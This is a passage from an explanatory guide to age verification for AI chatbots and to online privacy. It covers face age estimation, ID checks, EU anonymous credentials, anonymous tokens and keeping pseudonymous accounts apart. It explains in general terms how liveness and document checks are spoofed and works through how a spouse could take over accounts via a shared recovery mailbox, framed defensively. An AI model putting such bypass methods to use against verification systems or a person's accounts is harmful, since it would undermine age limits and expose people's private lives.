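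Some of these groups are small, and the margin of error on the largest figures is three or four points. Still, a service that bought the Innovatrics algorithm because of its average score would have protected girls born in East Africa much less well than any other group in the table, so a buyer should ask for the worst group's figure.

Newer entries have narrowed some gaps. In February 2026 an algorithm from ROC reached an average error of 2.5 years for women born in South Asia, the lowest of any entry, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In the results of 15 May 2026, which the trade site covered in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Innovatrics' average error for East Africans of both sexes fell below 3.5 years. An Entrust algorithm wrongly turned back 6.0% of women and 12.8%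 of men. The lowest rate of minors passing at a threshold of 25 was Dermalog's 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. That is worse than several 2025 figures for the whole 14-to-17 group, which presumably reflects a harder mix of ages or photographs rather than a decline in performance.

All of these photographs are official ones, so the results may overstate how accurate the technology is in everyday use. Among people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's average error was 2.4 years on mugshots and 4.3 years on the border webcam shots, where heads tilt and contrast is low. A selfie taken lying down in dim light is probably more like the webcam shots. But a phone app can prompt the user to move into better light, and the test did not include such prompts.

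The estimate for one face also varies between images. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose almost every day since 2000. The estimates had a spread of about two years even for the steadiest algorithms, and they were around five years too high on average. In a one-minute video of one researcher, the estimates changed between frames while he sat still, changed more when he talked or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

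Retries can therefore let many more minors pass. If each attempt were an independent draw with a 6.7% chance of success, a 17-year-old with five attempts would pass 29% of the time. The true figure is lower, because part of the error comes from the face itself and repeats on every attempt, as Kalina's five-year error did. But a service that allows unlimited attempts and accepts the highest estimate loses much of its accuracy. It should cap the attempts and average the estimates. Teenagers can also try to look older, or hand the phone to someone older.

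Face estimation helps least with the adults whom behavioral prediction most often mistakes for minors. These adults are likely to be young and to use the service at the same hours and for the same subjects as students. Suppose half of the 46,000 misclassified adults in the illustrative example are aged 18 to 20, and the service sends them to a face check like Yoti's that passes only people it estimates to be at least 25. At most a quarter of those 23,000 would pass, and more than 17,000 would have to produce a document. OpenAI does not publish the threshold that Persona applies to selfies, and Persona was not among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results.

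### Matching a document to a live face

Identity verification, with its document photo and live selfie, is the most intrusive common method. The vendor's software typically works through five steps.

1. It reads the name, date of birth, expiry date and number from the image.
2. It looks for signs of forgery, such as the wrong typeface, a misplaced photograph or a number in the wrong format.
3. It tests whether the selfie comes from a living person in front of the camera.
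4. It compares the selfie with the photograph on the document and scores the likeness.
5. It passes, fails or refers the case to a human reviewer.

A strict cutoff for the likeness score rejects people who have aged, lost weight or grown a beard since the photograph, while a loose one accepts a similar-looking relative, such as a sister. Blurry photographs, unreadable or expired documents and technical faults, all of which Anthropic lists as failures, are probably more common. These problems affect people with old phones, worn documents or no documents.

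Anthropic asks for this check on Claude when a user wants certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, and for other safety or compliance reasons. The user needs a physical document and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards, but not photocopies, screenshots, student cards, temporary paper IDs or mobile driver's licenses. Someone verifying an organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A user who fails can retry several times or switch to another document and, if those fail, write to Anthropic through a help form.

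Persona holds the images and Anthropic makes no copies, but Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, and it discloses the data only in response to valid legal demands. The help page gives no deletion date, though Anthropic, as data controller, decides when the data is deleted.

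| Check | What the vendor handles | What the AI company learns | Stated deletion of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Nothing | A guess at the user's age group, drawn from her own activity | No images involved |
| ChatGPT's appeal (Persona) | Selfie, ID or both | Date of birth or an age prediction | Within 7 days |
| Claude's ID check (Persona) | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie | Who the user is, if staff open the record | No period given |
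| Claude's age check (Yoti) | Selfie, ID or an "over 18" attribute from Yoti's app | Pass or fail | After the check |

Claude's two checks have different purposes, so a user who gets a prompt should see which one it is before getting out her passport. If the Robin Vale account were given the ID check, Anthropic's staff could link Hanna's legal name to her questions about the divorce. A ChatGPT appeal would not give OpenAI her name, but Persona would have it for up to a week.

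Companies need to handle appeals as carefully as the age check itself. The Discord users whose ID images leaked in 2025 had sent them in to dispute an age decision. A company that deletes images promptly after the automated check may still have copies attached to appeals.

OpenAI does not let parents verify a teenager's age on the child's behalf. If ChatGPT wrongly moves a 16-year-old's account to the adult version, the teenager has to complete the check that restores the limits, and few are likely to do so promptly.

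### Faked faces and documents

The results so far cover only people who weren't trying to deceive the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues excluded disguises, cosmetics and attempts to fool the camera from their test. NIST's overview of the program lists the detection of deceptive photographs, and of images that blend two people's faces, as separate tests. An algorithm that passes 2% of 17-year-olds at an immigration counter may therefore pass many more who are trying to get through, and its score for age accuracy doesn't measure how many.

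An attacker can get a fake face into a live check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something up to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the software a video file or a generated face as though the camera had recorded it. To catch presentation attacks, the software looks for depth, skin texture and natural movement, or asks the user to turn her head. These tests help less against injection attacks, because a generator can produce a face that turns on request, so the vendor has to establish that the video came from a real camera on an unmodified phone. The standard that vendors usually cite for their liveness tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, deals with presentation attacks, so a buyer should ask separately for results against injected video, including the share of attacks that got through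 and the share of honest users rejected at the same setting.

Document checks that use only a photograph have a related weakness, because they rely on appearance, which image generators can imitate well. The two lines of code at the foot of a passport's photo page include check digits, but these catch misreadings, not forgeries, since anyone can compute them. The passport's chip carries the issuing state's digital signature, which a forger can't compute, but a photograph doesn't capture it. Anthropic's rule against scans and screenshots makes a stolen image harder to reuse, provided the software can tell a card from a picture of one.

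Cheats can also use genuine documents. Two people's photographs can be blended into one portrait that matches both of them, and if an issuing office accepts it, the resulting document is otherwise genuine. A simpler method is to have a willing adult take the selfie with her own ID and then hand over the account. The check works as designed, because both the document and the face are real. Only a later check would reveal the swap, and repeating checks often enough to catch it would intrude on every other user.

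Successful fakes are hard to spot individually but show up in bulk, when the same face appears under several names, dozens of licenses share a background or shadow, or a burst of new accounts passes within an hour. To find these patterns, a vendor has to compare each submission with earlier ones, which it can't do with images it has deleted. A vendor that deletes images after seven days can compare only a week's worth of submissions unless it keeps something derived from the face or document for longer. Anyone judging a vendor should therefore ask whether its promise to delete covers face templates and document fingerprints as well as pictures.

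Some documents, such as mobile driver's licenses, carry the issuer's signature, which a service can verify directly. A generated image would fail that test however convincing it looked. Claude's ID check doesn't accept mobile driver's licenses.

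## Proving a fact without revealing a name

A signature that a service can check for itself also lets people prove a fact without giving their name. An office that has seen Hanna's passport can sign a statement, called a credential, that the holder of her phone is over 18. A chatbot can accept the credential without learning who she is. It protects her less if two services that have seen it, or a service and the office that signed it, can later compare their records.

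### From issue to verification

The European Union is building an app that verifies a person's age without revealing their name, and the European Commission's *Threat Model* (2026) describes how it works. Suppose Hanna lived in Denmark and used the app for the Robin Vale account.

1. An approved issuer checks Hanna's age once, using her passport or national electronic ID. Her phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in secure hardware, if it has any. The issuer signs a short statement containing "over 18: true", an expiry date and the phone's public key.
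2. The app stores the signed statement, which contains no name or date of birth.
3. The chatbot asks for proof and sends a random number that it has never used before. The app shows Hanna which site is asking. She approves with a PIN or fingerprint, and the phone signs the random number with its private key.
4. The chatbot checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and the phone's signature. It also checks that the issuer is on a list that the Commission publishes.

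A recorded answer can't be reused, because each request contains a different random number. The published list protects Hanna's privacy by letting the chatbot check everything without contacting the issuer, so the issuer gets no message when she uses the credential.

### Three ways to present a credential

Step 3 can work in several ways, and they differ in how easily someone can link two presentations.

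The simplest uses salted hashes. A full identity credential holds a dozen facts, and if Hanna deleted her name from it, the issuer's signature would no longer match. The issuer therefore signs a list of digests instead of the facts themselves. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit digest that nobody can feasibly reverse. But a thief could find a birth date by trying every possible one, as with passport numbers, so the issuer mixes in a long random number, the salt:

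digest = SHA-256(salt, name of the fact, value)

Cryptographers call this a commitment. The digest hides the value because nobody can guess the salt, and it fixes the value because nobody can find a different value and salt that give the same digest. To show one fact, the phone sends the signed list of digests with the salt and value for that fact, and the service recomputes the digest. The sample credential in the European Commission's *Annex A* contains one fact, "over 18", with a 256-bit salt.

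This is selective disclosure, and it hides facts well. But it can still reveal that two visitors are the same person, because the digests, the issuer's signature and the phone's public key are identical each time. If the operators of the chatbot and the epilepsy forum compared these values, they would see that Robin Vale and quietheron use the same phone.

Issuing credentials in batches removes the repetition. The EU app receives about thirty at once, each with its own signature and phone key, and deletes each one after a single use. The issuer gives the whole batch the same validity times, so that the times can't be used to link the credentials. Two services then have nothing in common to compare. But if the issuer kept copies of all thirty and the forum handed over the one it received, together they could link Hanna's name to quietheron. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) make this point in *Enabling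 Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* and add that batches burden issuers and wallets with large numbers of credentials and keys.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone sends only evidence that it has a credential, not the credential itself. In the EU app, the proof shows that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential contains "over 18: true", that it hasn't expired, and that the phone can sign the service's random number with the matching key. The service sees neither the signature nor the phone's key.

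A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr lets anyone prove they know a number without revealing it. In this small example, all arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. Hanna's secret is *x* = 7, and her public value is *y* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

1. Her phone picks a random *r* = 5 and sends *t* = 2⁵ mod 23 = 9.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
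3. The phone sends *s* = *r* + *cx* = 26, reduced modulo 11 to 4. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
4. The service checks that 2ˢ equals *t* × *yᶜ*. Both sides come to 16.

A cheat who doesn't know *x* can prepare an answer to only one challenge, and with realistic numbers there are too many possible challenges to guess which one will come. The service learns nothing about *x*, because it could have produced the same conversation alone by choosing *s* and *c* first and working out the *t* that fits. In this example *y* would still identify Hanna, so a proof about a credential has to hide *y* as well and show that an issuer signed it.

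Bormann and Lehmann roughly estimate that a proof over the signatures issuers already use takes 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes. Proofs over signatures designed for the purpose would need about 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte, but the secure chips in phones don't support those signatures.

| Design | Two services compare records | A service and the issuer pool records |
|---|---|---|
| One credential with salted hashes, reused | They can link the visits | They can link the visits and find the name |
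| Single-use credentials in batches | They can't, unless the app reuses one | They can find the name if both kept copies |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | They can't | They can't |

The table covers only the credential. *What's wrong with EU age verification* (vrypan, 2026) lists other ways to undo the protection, including browser fingerprinting, usage reports that record which sites asked for proof, and cancellation checks that reveal where somebody used a credential. A forum that requires an email address can also link Hanna through that address. Plain credentials, even single-use ones, show which issuer signed them, which usually reveals the holder's country. Learning that an EU resident is from Germany gives 2.4 bits of identifying information, while Cyprus gives nearly 9, about as much as her birthday.

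### One person, one account

A proof of age lets one adult open a thousand accounts. To prevent that without asking for names, a service can use a tag that is different for each service but always the same for one person:

tag = hash(secret, name of the service)

The secret is a random number on Hanna's phone. When she opens an account with the chatbot, her phone sends the tag for the chatbot, and the chatbot stores it. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone sends the same tag. The forum gets a different tag, and nobody without the secret can tell that the two belong together. The phone must also send a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the tag from a secret an issuer has certified, since otherwise Hanna could invent a new secret for every account.

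The scheme breaks in several ways if the designers are careless:

- If the issuer knows the secret, it can compute Hanna's tag for every service and look her up. The phone should create the secret, and the issuer should certify it without seeing it.
- If the issuer certifies a new secret whenever someone reports a lost phone, a banned user can "lose" his phone and come back.
- If a site can choose the name that goes into the hash, two sites can agree on one name and receive the same tag. The app should take the name from the site's verified web address.
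- Anyone who obtains the secret later, for instance by seizing the phone, can find all her accounts.

A tag would let a service recognize a banned user without storing anything derived from his passport. The EU app doesn't offer one because its designers deliberately left out anything a site could use to recognize a returning visitor.

In August 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a general version that they called personhood credentials. They were concerned that AI could soon run large numbers of convincing fake people. They required that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that no one, including the issuer, be able to connect the holder's uses of it at different services. If there are five issuers, one person could hold five credentials, which still severely limits a bot operator. The credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that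 a person is using it. Hanna could give hers to an AI agent or sell it. Adler and colleagues listed such transfers among the risks, along with exclusion and the power of issuers.

The best-known deployment is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device photographs the user's irises to establish that she hasn't enrolled before, and each app then receives its own tag for her. Enrollment is the weak point for privacy, because the system must compare each newcomer's eyes with those of everyone before her to keep anyone from enrolling twice. In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered the company to let users delete their data properly.

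Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a June 2025 essay that even with perfect cryptography, a limit of one account per person stops people from having several pseudonyms. He added that a government or employer could force someone to hand over the secret behind the tags. Hanna, for example, uses the same chatbot for her work account and for Robin Vale, so a strict limit would make her give up one of them. A service can loosen the limit by adding a counter to the hash. If the counter can be 1, 2 or 3, each person can have three accounts that the service can't connect, and spammers are still limited to three.

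### Using a chatbot without tying each request to an account

Accounts also let a company collect payment and limit use. Even if Hanna never gives her name, every question she asks as Robin Vale goes into one history, and a single clue to her identity can link all of it to her. Anonymous tokens let the company check that a question comes from a paying customer without learning which one.

Most such tokens depend on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s. They let the company sign something it can't see. In a toy example using arithmetic modulo 33, the company's private exponent is 7, and anyone can check its signatures with the public exponent, 3.

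1. Hanna's phone picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It sends 5 × 2³ mod 33 = 7.
2. Hanna is logged in, so the company charges her account. It signs by computing 7⁷ mod 33 = 28.
3. The phone divides by the blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. Later, without logging in, the phone sends a question along with 5 and 14. The company checks that 14³ mod 33 = 5 and that nobody has spent this token before.

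The company signed a 7 and later received a 5 and a 14. It can't match the 7 to either token, because for any token it receives, some blinding number would have turned that token into 7. Real systems use numbers of about 600 digits and hash the token first.

Internet engineers standardized tokens of this kind in 2024 under the name Privacy Pass, and the paid search engine Kagi began offering them to subscribers in February 2025. Apple uses blind signatures for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. An outside company relays the requests so that Apple doesn't see the phone's network address, which could link them just as an account would.

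Obtaining tokens one at a time is clumsy for a chatbot that allows, say, 100 questions a day. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a design that engineers proposed for standardization in 2025, lets a user present one credential up to a fixed number of times. It works much like the per-service tag. The phone computes a tag from its secret, the date and a counter, and proves that the counter is between 1 and 100 without revealing it. Each of the day's first 100 questions carries a different tag, and the company can't connect the tags to each other. The 101st question has to reuse a tag, so the company refuses it.

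Tokens can't hide Hanna's identity if her question mentions the hospital, the divorce and the epilepsy. If she buys a token at 11:02 and spends it at 11:03, the timing also identifies her, so phones should fetch tokens well in advance. A dishonest company could sign each customer's tokens with a different key and recognize them that way. It can't do this if it publishes one key and phones check that they have received that key. Tokens also prevent the company from remembering Hanna's earlier conversations for her, or noticing that fifty innocent-looking questions about toxins came from one person. They are therefore better suited to everyday use than to the cyberattack and biology capabilities for which companies vet their customers.

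### The EU app against its design

On 15 April 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the age app was technically ready and "completely anonymous". A few days later, in *Identity and Age Verification*, a talk for the web standards body W3C, Whalen (2026) questioned whether the app was ready. By then the security consultant Paul Moore had published a list of its faults.

The EU's age verification app had several faults in its protections on the phone. According to CyberInsider's *EU's official age verification app found exposing sensitive user data*, the app kept its PIN, its count of failed attempts and its fingerprint setting in a file that an attacker could edit. The attacker could reset the PIN, clear the count or turn off the fingerprint check, and still use the credentials already in the app. Editing the file would normally require deep control of the phone, and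 the attacker would gain only an "over 18" proof with no name attached. The app also stored photos and biometric data unencrypted, as TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem* reported, and this fault was worse for privacy.

Moore also built a browser extension that answered websites in place of the app. EFF described it as making the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly, but a replay like that should fail because each request contains a new random number. Moore says in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) that he copied the Android app and removed the ID checks, and CyberInsider's description matches his. So the weakness was probably that a website couldn't tell a copy from the real app. The usual remedy is for issuers to give credentials only to apps they can recognize as genuine.

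The passport check had a more basic fault. The reference app reads the chip, checks its signatures and matches the holder's face, all on the phone, and then sends the issuer a date of birth. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* pointed out that the issuer has no evidence that any of this happened. Yivi makes a competing wallet, so it has an interest in the matter, but the Commission now concedes the point. It warns in its threat model that the phone's owner can manipulate the check and that national apps must not use it as it stands. The fix is for the phone to send the signed data from the chip, which the issuer can verify, but the issuer then also sees the holder's name and document number. Yivi recommends that issuers extract the birth date and discard the rest immediately.

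In July, Moore bypassed a newer version with an extension that forwarded a website's QR code to a real phone elsewhere. The phone produced a genuine proof, so better signatures can't stop this attack. To prevent it, the Commission relies on a check that the phone and the browser are near each other, which is part of the app's default connection to websites. But the design includes a fallback without that check for browsers that lack the connection, and a teenager who wants to cheat can choose such a browser.

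| Fault | What the Commission has done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data and settings exposed on the phone | Released a new version on 17 April; later reported a penetration test of the delays after wrong PINs | Each country must harden its own app |
| Copied apps | In August, required issuers to check that an app is genuine | Issuers must apply the check every time, and a stolen signing key would defeat it |
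| No proof that a passport was read | Ruled out the phone-only check for national apps | Each country must add a check on the issuer's side or use electronic ID |
| Relayed requests | Put a nearness check in the default connection | The fallback lacks it, and an adult in the same room can always help |
| Zero-knowledge proofs only in a demonstration build | In August, made them the required method where a phone supports them | National apps must switch them on, and services must be able to check them |

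The zero-knowledge proofs matter most for the promise of anonymity. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* reported that in April they were ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones. Yivi later found them in a demonstration build that the official verification software couldn't read, so in practice users had the protection of single-use batches. The proofs rely on Longfellow, a Google code library. Outside experts reviewed the scheme three times in 2025, and a journal published the underlying research in 2026, so an EU document quoted by Yivi that called the scheme unreviewed is out of date.

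The European Commission's *Latest Releases* now lists a newer iPhone version of the reference code, from October, with an updated Longfellow library, and an Android version from 7 November. The Commission still describes both as unsuitable for production as they are, and it is unclear from the release notes whether the proofs are turned on in any national app. A user in a pilot country should therefore assume that their app uses batches unless the national agency states otherwise.

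### Where the wallets stand

The age app is a stopgap until citizens have digital identity wallets, which EU law requires every member state to offer by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that can hold an identity card, driver's license, diplomas and other credentials. Four weeks before the deadline, France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland were still piloting the age check as part of their national wallets. In November, the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* added instructions for testing the Danish and French versions. Adoption of the age app may be uneven. Biometric Update's *EU updates age verification blueprint app amid debate on social media restrictions* reported in 2025 that Estonia and Belgium were resisting it.

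The wallet law forbids issuers and others to obtain data that would let them track what people do with their wallets. Only zero-knowledge proofs fully meet that aim, but van Gend (2026) notes in *Europe's Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality* that the law doesn't require them. Bormann and Lehmann explain that the wallets lack them so far because official identity credentials may use only cryptography that the EU's cybersecurity agency has approved. The wallet must also tie those credentials to secure hardware, which supports one older type of signature. Standards bodies are working on proofs compatible with that hardware for a second version of the wallet. Age proofs can use zero-knowledge proofs sooner because they fall under a lower security level. In a new national wallet, Hanna's proof that she is over 18 might therefore be unlinkable while her identity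 card and diploma are not.

Burt (2026) reported in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that a proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services, with the wallets as the long-term means of verification.

### EFF's objections

EFF's most serious charge is that the issuer "could track every time that credential is used". This is true of systems where the user fetches a token from the issuer at each login, or where the service asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid. In the EU design with zero-knowledge proofs, the issuer can't do this because it gets no message when a credential is used, and it would find nothing to match even if a service gave it every proof it had received.

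The charge is partly right for single-use batches. A government could order an issuer to keep copies and a service to hand over what it received. The Commission relies on law and audits to prevent this, which may not reassure people who distrust the government. Even without such an order, the issuer can learn something about a user's activity. A batch lasts for thirty checks or three months, whichever comes first, so someone who requests another after a week has evidently visited many age-restricted sites. And because an app may fall back to plain credentials when a service can't handle the proofs, a service that wanted linkable records would have a reason to claim that it couldn't handle them.

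EFF also fears that a government could press an issuer to cut someone off, and no cryptography prevents this. Everyone has to renew at least every three months, and an issuer can refuse. Because the issuer doesn't know which websites a person uses, it can't block her from just one, so a refusal would shut her out of everything that requires the proof. Independent issuers would reduce the danger, as would a rule that services must offer another way to prove age.

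The "single point of failure" is real, but it differs from the leaks of passport images that people usually fear. The issuer doesn't have to keep identity data, and the app keeps only "over 18". A thief who stole an issuer's signing key could forge proofs for up to three months, which would undermine the age limit but reveal nobody's name. The full wallets pose a more serious risk because they hold far more data, as EFF noted.

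In an earlier critique, EFF objected that any website can request a proof, because the EU dropped a plan to make services register first. The Commission replies that a site which asks without good reason learns only that a visitor is over 18. That is a fair answer for a single request, but it doesn't address how often sites will ask. Van Gend expects them to ask more often as proofs become easier, and to turn away anybody who refuses. People who refuse could then lose access to much of the internet, even though their names stay private.

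EFF's strongest argument is that some people can't take part at all. Refugees without papers, people who share a phone and people who go online at a library may have no way to get or show a credential. The Commission keeps plain credentials partly to support older phones, but that doesn't help people who lack a phone or documents.

Anonymity also makes cheating harder to police. Pinkas (2026) describes an adult, Bob, who proves his age on behalf of a twelve-year-old. Since nobody can identify Bob, he can do the same for strangers and charge for it. If his phone used batches of credentials, limiting how many batches each person can get would slow him down, but a phone that uses zero-knowledge proofs can reuse a single credential. A per-service tag would stop him from opening a hundred accounts on one site. It would also let that site recognize him on every visit, which may be acceptable for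 a chatbot where he has an account anyway, but not for a site that adults visit without one.

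## Keeping several identities apart

If the Robin Vale and quietheron accounts share a phone number, even the most private age proof can't keep them separate. To keep identities apart, a person has to find the details those identities share and use different ones for each.

### Why people keep more than one

People keep separate identities to stop colleagues seeing their family photographs, to hide from a violent former partner, to talk about an illness or their sexuality, to criticize an employer or a government, or to study extremist forums without becoming a target. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) warns against assuming that only people escaping censorship want privacy.

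Reddit, a large discussion site, has no built-in way to post anonymously, so its users open "throwaways", extra accounts that they don't connect to their usual ones. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people use throwaways differently depending on their gender and how anonymous they feel. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (2020) sums up two other studies. Andalibi and colleagues (2016) found that many people used throwaways to describe stigmatized experiences in Reddit's mental health communities. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury (2015) found that throwaway posts were more negative and more self-focused, and showed lower self-esteem.

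These studies don't prove that anonymity makes people open up, since people with the worst troubles may be the most likely to create throwaway accounts. Either way, a rule of one account per person would affect those people most.

### How to separate them

1. List every identity and the accounts that belong to it. Searching each mailbox for "verify your email" finds most of them, and the browser's saved passwords find others.
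2. For each pair of identities, name the people or companies that must never connect them. Four identities make six pairs and eight make 28, because *n* identities make *n*(*n* − 1)/2.
3. Check each pair against the table below and separate every channel they share.
4. Look at the accounts as a stranger would. Search for each username, then start a password reset on each account and see what hint the service shows. Many display part of the recovery address or phone number.

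Hanna has four identities, counting her private one under her legal name, which she uses with her bank, doctor and family. Her work and private identities can stay linked, because the hospital already has her legal name and home address. The other five pairs of identities need to be kept apart.

Links also chain together. If Hanna joins a gardening site as quietheron and then gives it her real name, she has connected her real name to her epilepsy without deciding to. Sorting identities into groups that share nothing with each other is therefore safer than judging each link alone.

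| Channel | How it links two accounts | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Both services store it, and a leak from either exposes it | A mailbox or alias for each identity, though the alias provider knows them all |
| Phone number | Services and friends already know it | An authenticator app where the service allows one, or a second number |
| Payment | The card carries her legal name | A free plan or prepaid card |
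| Device and browser | Cookies, saved logins, network address and device settings match | A browser profile for each identity deals with cookies and logins, but not with the address or most settings |
| Contacts | An app matches her number with other people's address books and suggests her to them | Refusing access to contacts and withholding the number |
| Recovery address | One mailbox can reset several accounts | Recovery codes, or a different address for each group |
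| Sign-in through Google or Apple | The sign-in company sees which services she uses | A separate login; Apple's relay address hides her email from the service, not from Apple |
| Username | People search for it | A new name for each group |
| AI assistant memory | Facts from one part of her life turn up in another | Separate accounts |

Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011) showed in *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* that they could link a significant portion of people's profiles on different services by username alone. Rarer usernames are stronger evidence that accounts share an owner, so two accounts called "quietheron" probably belong to the same person, while two called "anna88" may not.

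Timing can also link accounts. People tend to do similar tasks in one sitting. *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums* (2022) describes how this exposes anonymous peer reviewers, whose comments on several papers appear close together, and Wikipedia editors who use a second account for privacy. If Hanna posts under her own name on a public site, she shouldn't post as quietheron a minute later. Even if she separates every channel, a language model may link her accounts from what she writes, as Lermen and colleagues showed.

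### A forum that gave its users away

Some sites assign pseudonyms to their users, and a careless scheme can undo a user's efforts to keep identities apart. Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, gave each poster a four-character name such as c2b1. The name stayed the same within a discussion and changed in the next, so that readers could follow a poster's argument but not track the poster across discussions.

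Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024), in *Anonymity and Identity Online*, guessed the method and confirmed it with three posts of their own. The site joined the discussion's public number to the poster's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), ran the result through the hash function SHA-1, and displayed characters 10 to 13 of the output. The calculation used no secret value, so anyone could repeat it.

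1. There are 2³² possible addresses of the kind the site accepted, about 4.3 billion. A computer can try them all for any discussion.
2. Four characters allow 16⁴ = 65,536 names, so about 65,536 addresses fit any one post.
3. The same person's name in a second discussion fits another 65,536 or so. By chance, two such sets share only about one address. In an example the researchers worked through, the true address was the only one in both sets.
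4. An outsider doesn't know which posts share an author. The researchers therefore counted how often each address fitted the names that appeared within a short period, and accepted only those that came up far more often than chance could explain. Their threshold was a probability of about one in 100 billion.

Recovering the IP addresses took almost nine quadrillion hashes, but the researchers estimated that someone could repeat the work for roughly $1,000 in rented computer time. They recovered 47,630 addresses and linked them to 66.1% of about seven million posts made over 12 years. Around 15% of posts came from university networks. Years earlier, the forum's administrator had offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess his IP address, and the researchers were almost certain they had found it.

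They named nobody, and stressed that an IP address is not a person. A whole campus can share one, and a phone's address changes often. But they added that several posts from one address can sometimes reveal who wrote them. A post about a small department, sent from a home connection in a small town, might be enough.

The site changed its scheme the day after the paper's abstract appeared, but the change couldn't protect names that archives had already copied. The operator could have avoided the problem by drawing names at random, or by adding a long secret to the hash, as a service should when it stores codes for passport numbers. Users can't see whether a site has done this. Hanna can reduce the damage by reaching the epilepsy forum through a VPN, which replaces her address with its own, though she then has to trust the VPN company.

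### Four identities and one recovery address

Email providers ask for a second address in case a user forgets her password. Suppose Hanna gave her family address when she opened the mailboxes for Robin Vale and quietheron, and the hospital's payroll site has the same address on file. Her husband has kept the old laptop, which is still signed in to the family mailbox.

1. He searches it for "recovery" and finds two notices confirming that it is now the recovery address for the other mailboxes. He has linked Hanna to both pseudonyms without breaking into anything.
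2. He asks the email provider to reset Robin Vale's password. The code arrives on the laptop.
3. From Robin Vale's mailbox he resets the chatbot password and reads what Hanna has asked about the divorce.
4. He does the same for quietheron and learns about the epilepsy, then uses the payroll site's reset link to see her salary.

A strong login wouldn't have helped Hanna. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) shows why with a diagram called an account access graph. If an attacker needs every item in a group, such as a password and a phone code, the group is as strong as its strongest item. If any one of several routes is enough to get in, the account is as weak as the weakest route. With a password rated 2, a phone code rated 3 and an exposed recovery mailbox rated 1, the quietheron mailbox scores min(max(2, 3), 1) = 1. The phone code doesn't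 raise the score until Hanna closes the recovery route.

*A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) cites a study of 239 websites, most of which used email as the standard way to recover an account. Some services add checks when a reset looks suspicious. According to *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024), Google asked for further authentication, while LinkedIn only set a puzzle that was meant to block bots and wouldn't delay a person for long.

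| Identity | What the family mailbox opens | Recovery after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Any shop, club or account that resets by email | Recovery codes for the mailbox itself |
| Work | The payroll site | The hospital's help desk, in person |
| Robin Vale | Her mailbox, then the chatbot | Recovery codes on paper |
| quietheron | Her mailbox, then the forum | Recovery codes on a separate sheet |

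Hanna should first change the family mailbox's password, sign out every other device and check for rules that forward her mail. If she starts with the other mailboxes, notices about each change will appear on the laptop. She should then remove the shared address from the other accounts, and after that delete the old notices. If her husband has already read them, new passwords will keep him out of the accounts, but she will also need new pseudonyms so that he can't recognize her.

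A recovery code is a long random string that the service issues once. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web logins, describes these codes as generally the most secure and efficient way to recover an account, provided the user stores them safely and doesn't lose them. If Hanna loses both her password and the code, she may be locked out for good. She also shouldn't write the account names on her code sheets, since anyone who found the sheets together could link the accounts.

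The survey also covers letting users name a trusted person who can help them back into their account. As a safeguard, the service warns the account holder and waits before granting access, but this fails if she has died. A relative who wants only the family photographs may then come across years of messages. Hanna would naturally choose her sister, who is also the person most likely to recognize quietheron.

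### The costs of many accounts

Every new identity needs passwords, and people reuse them. In its 2025 breach report, the telecoms company Verizon examined logs from password-stealing malware and found that only 49% of the median user's passwords across different services were distinct. A thief who has stolen one account can use a reused password to open others. If the password is unusual and appears in two leaked databases, it also links the accounts. A password manager solves the reuse problem, but it stores a list of all Hanna's identities behind one master password. That is usually worth the risk, though she might keep quietheron in a separate vault.

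Good passwords don't protect data stolen from the service itself. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that about 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which overtook stolen logins as the most common way into an organization for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. A person's risk therefore grows with the number of services that hold her data, including those she has forgotten. If each service had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, somebody with four accounts would face a 7.8% chance of at least one, and somebody with twelve a 21.5% chance. Deleting an old account is safer than abandoning it, and the email account linked to it should be deleted last, since the service may send a confirmation there.

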